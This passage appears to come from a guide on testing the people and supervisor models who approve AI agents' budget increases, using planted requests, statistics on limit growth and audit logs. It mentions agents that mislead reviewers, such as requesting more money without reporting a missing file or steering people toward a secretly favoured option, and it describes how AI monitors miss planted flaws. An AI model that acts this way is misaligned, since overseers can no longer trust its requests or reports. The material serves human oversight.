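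Mistakes on large requests do more harm, so an attentive reviewer ought to refuse or question more of them. Mitchell and colleagues propose also tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Owners may prepare large requests more carefully, though, so an equally low refusal rate in every size band is only a reason to look further. Comparing refusal rates by position in the batch also helps. If the software shuffles each batch, the last five requests are on average as good as the first five, so a lower refusal rate at the end suggests fatigue.

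A reviewer who cuts a requested increase from $100 to $85 must have looked at what the remaining runs cost. If the agent spends only $70, about 18% of the approved increase goes unspent. A large unspent share, month after month, means that reviewers are approving padded requests. A small share doesn't prove good judgment, because an agent stuck in a loop spends everything it gets, so the log should also record whether the agent finished the work described in the request.

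All of these figures become less useful once reviewers know that somebody is scoring them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer whose manager counts how many requests they reduce can take $5 off every request without reading any, and owners who expect a 15% cut will set their agents to ask for more.

### When to review a limit from zero

The limit ratio is different because it measures the combined result of many decisions, whoever made them. With standing increases of 10% a month, the research agent's ratio would be 1.46 after four increases and 3.1 after a year. When the ratio reaches 1.5, the organisation should stop adjusting the current figure and review the limit from zero. For the research agent, that would happen at the fifth request.

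A trigger of 1.5 is a compromise. Bad luck alone can push this agent's limit to 1.2 or 1.3 times the original over a year or two, so a lower trigger would often cause needless reviews. A much higher one would let the limit double before a review. The trigger also catches slow growth that follows the rules. If the baseline rises by the permitted 20% a year, the ratio reaches 1.44 after two years, and the third rise would take it past the trigger to 1.73.

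In a review from zero, the reviewers ignore the current limit and decide what limit they would set if the agent were new. If the owner plans 50 runs a month and past runs averaged $25, the expected cost is $1,250. With that many runs, a 10% margin covers nearly all the chance variation, so the limit would be $1,375, provided the results are worth that much. The new limit becomes the baseline and the ratio restarts at 1, but the old $1,000 should stay in the log.

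The ratio can understate growth in two ways. An agent that gets a temporary $100 increase every month keeps a ratio of 1.0 while it costs up to $13,200 a year instead of $12,000, so it makes sense to compute a second ratio from the year's total allowance (here 1.1). And if a team retires the agent and gives its replacement the same limit, the ratio restarts at 1 for the same work, so the original limit should be tied to the project.

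### Planting requests that ought to be refused

A reviewer can appear active on all of these measures and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with a coding agent on a program with a planted defect, which made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. In 65 of 71 attempts, people did some further checking, so an activity log would have made them look conscientious. But many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which wouldn't necessarily expose the defect. They ran a check relevant to the task in 40 attempts. In 35 of those, the check produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and people fixed the defect this way in only 26.

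Testers can check directly whether reviewers catch bad requests by sending them some. Each test request looks like any other but should be refused for a reason the tester knows. For the research agent, a tester might take a real request for $100 to finish an experiment and change the form to show that the job has been failing for a week. Other tests could ask for a standing increase to cover a single experiment, or repeat a request that a reviewer refused last week.

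Testers can also replay real requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving people enough time and resources to establish the right answers for past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load. This is slower, but the test cases are realistic.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They would plant flaws throughout agents' work and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers behind them. They would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions reserved for people and measure how often people override them. As a reason for concern, they cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They report that no company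 has yet run, or at least published, such a test of the human reviewers behind its AI monitors.

For budgets, a tester has to decide where to insert the request. Putting it straight into the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer, while filing it where agents file theirs also tests the filter, and the result can be much worse. If the filter sends the reviewer 60% of bad requests and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the whole procedure stops only 48%. The organisation needs both kinds of test because it can't tell from the 48% which part to fix.

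### What airports have found

Airport security already tests its officers with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Officers see threats more often and learn whether they caught them, and their employer gets a hit rate, the share of inserted threats they caught. At many European airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to take more training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

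Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the test images. About 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, so that it seemed, for example, to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide a weapon, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the threats projected onto loose items in trays, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those projected into bags.

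Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would catch. Screeners could also learn to look for the software's mistakes instead of weapons. Hit rates are more useful for identifying who needs help, since screeners who do well on the inserted images also do better on a separate certification test. The study didn't measure whether threat image projection makes people better at finding real bombs, which would be hard to test at an airport because real bombs almost never turn up. In the laboratory, frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that worked for Wolfe's group, which is mildly encouraging.

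Reviewers might recognize a budget test by different signs, such as an agent that nobody has heard of, a link to an empty log, or a suspicious request that arrives every Tuesday at ten. A reviewer who phones the agent's owner will discover the test unless the owner has agreed to keep it secret, but should still pass, because a careful reviewer would ask the owner. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the inserted threats into real bags, where they look convincing, but keeping some on loose items so that screeners don't stop looking there. By the same reasoning, testers should plant some of their requests among the small, routine ones.

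Even realistic tests probably flatter reviewers somewhat, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose reviewers catch every planted request. They might be excellent, or they might have been lucky with a small number of tests. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch all of n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one for which this chance is 5%:

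(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

If reviewers catch every planted request, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. With 30 tests the bound is about 10% (9.5% exactly). With 10 tests it is about 26%, a little below the 30% that the approximation gives. If reviewers miss one of 30 tests, the bound rises to about 15%. These bounds apply only to requests that are as hard to judge as the planted ones.

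At one test per working day, a reviewer would need six weeks to take 30 tests and more than a year to take the 300 needed to show a miss rate below 1%. Testers can reach these totals sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but the pooled miss rate describes the team, so one person who approves everything could go unnoticed.

Detecting that review has collapsed takes far fewer tests. If the organisation investigates whenever a reviewer misses at least three of five tests, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad requests would trigger an investigation about 98% of the time, and one who catches 80% would trigger it about 6% of the time. Five tests spread over a week or two are therefore a sensible way to start.

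Planted tests also raise the share of bad requests a reviewer sees. If 2% of someone's 20 daily requests are bad, one planted bad request a day raises the share to nearly 7%. This should help reviewers catch bad requests but may also lead them to refuse more good ones, so the tester should plant some unusual but justified requests too, or have a second person re-examine a sample of real refusals.

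### What the tests cost

Each test takes about 3 minutes. A more serious danger is that an approved test raises a real limit. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text of the prompt. Budget software can avoid it by labelling each test in a field that the reviewer's screen doesn't show, and discarding any approval with that label before it reaches a limit. In case the label fails, a nightly check should look for increases that trace back to a test. Before the first real test, the tester should approve a few and confirm that no limit has changed. Tests must not count toward the agent's annual cap or the figures in the table. Testers should not place them among live incident requests, because a reviewer who suspects a test may hesitate during a real outage.

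The loss of trust is harder to control. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who feel tricked may start looking for tests instead of reading requests. It would be better to tell reviewers that tests happen, without saying when, and to reveal each test as soon as they have made their decision. Disclosure probably won't spoil the results, since Anthropic's testers did badly despite knowing about the evaluation. Managers should also agree in advance to use the results to change workloads, forms and training, and not to count them towards pay.

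*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes another test that needs no deception. The tester picks a finished piece of work and asks the reviewer to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. For a budget, the tester might ask what last month's $85 was for and what evidence supported it. Memory fades, so reviewers should have the log in front of them. The test shows whether the reviewer understands the work, but not whether they would have noticed a problem at the time.

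### Who tests, and what the log holds

The tester shouldn't review requests or own any of the agents, because both have a reason to want good results. An internal auditor or someone in finance would do, with help from an engineer who can make the requests convincing. Organisations whose mistakes could hurt outsiders may need outside examiners as well. Pistillo and colleagues recommend independent examination of AI companies' own assessments, but they report that in the most extensive one so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and the examiners had to drop a planned check on how much compute went to safety. An outside examiner of budget reviews should therefore get the full log. It needs to contain:

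- the request exactly as the reviewer saw it, including any later versions;
- when it arrived, when the reviewer opened it and decided, and its place in the batch;
- the reviewer, or the rule or supervisor model that decided, with any reason given;
- which evidence the reviewer opened and what questions they asked;
- the amounts requested, granted and spent, the end date, and the limit before, after and originally;
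- whether it was a test, in a field that reviewers can't see;
- when the decision took effect.

The last entry matters because a correct decision can take effect too late. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent renting computing power at $200 an hour would spend $500 in those two and a half hours.

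Supervisor models need the same tests. Apollo Research has planted failures of varying severity in real agents' records to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review miss. Testers could give a supervisor model for budgets hundreds of planted requests in an afternoon, and should repeat the test after every model update. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents too, by giving them tasks they can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file. An agent that responds by requesting another $100 without mentioning that the file is missing will probably mislead its reviewer about real work too.

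European law is beginning to require attention to automation bias, though not for most budget requests. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The research agent wouldn't normally be covered. A bank's loan-assessment agent would be, but the duty applies to oversight of its assessments, not its computing budget.

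Lawmakers have postponed these obligations from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test for automation bias, but results from planted cases would be useful evidence that a company's oversight works.

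### When reviewers fail

The pattern of missed tests helps show what to change. If reviewers catch nine of ten tests early in a batch and four of ten late in it, they are getting too many requests in one sitting. The organisation can shorten the batches, raise the amount that software approves automatically, or raise a baseline that is clearly too low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing requests down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when there are more requests than reviewers can handle.

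Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a move to other work or retraining for a reviewer who misses tests that others catch. Moving reviewers to other work is the easiest to arrange in advance, and a reviewer who knows that the job lasts a month has less reason to feel accused when it ends.

If every reviewer misses the same kind of request, even early in the day, rotation won't help. The form may lack the evidence they need. If the evidence is already there, the decision should move elsewhere. Fixed rules could settle the clear cases, and a supervisor model could take over small increases, provided it passes the tests that the reviewers failed. Large requests could go to someone who has more time and knows the project better. People should still make some of the decisions, because reviewers who never decide anything lose the skill to take over when the model fails.

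Failed tests also cast doubt on decisions the reviewers have already made. Suppose they caught 5 of 30 planted requests, or one in six, and a second look confirms they rightly refused 4 real requests over the same period. If the planted requests were about as hard to catch as the real bad ones, roughly 24 bad requests arrived and the reviewers approved 20. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but it is enough to justify re-examining old approvals, starting with standing increases because they are still in force.
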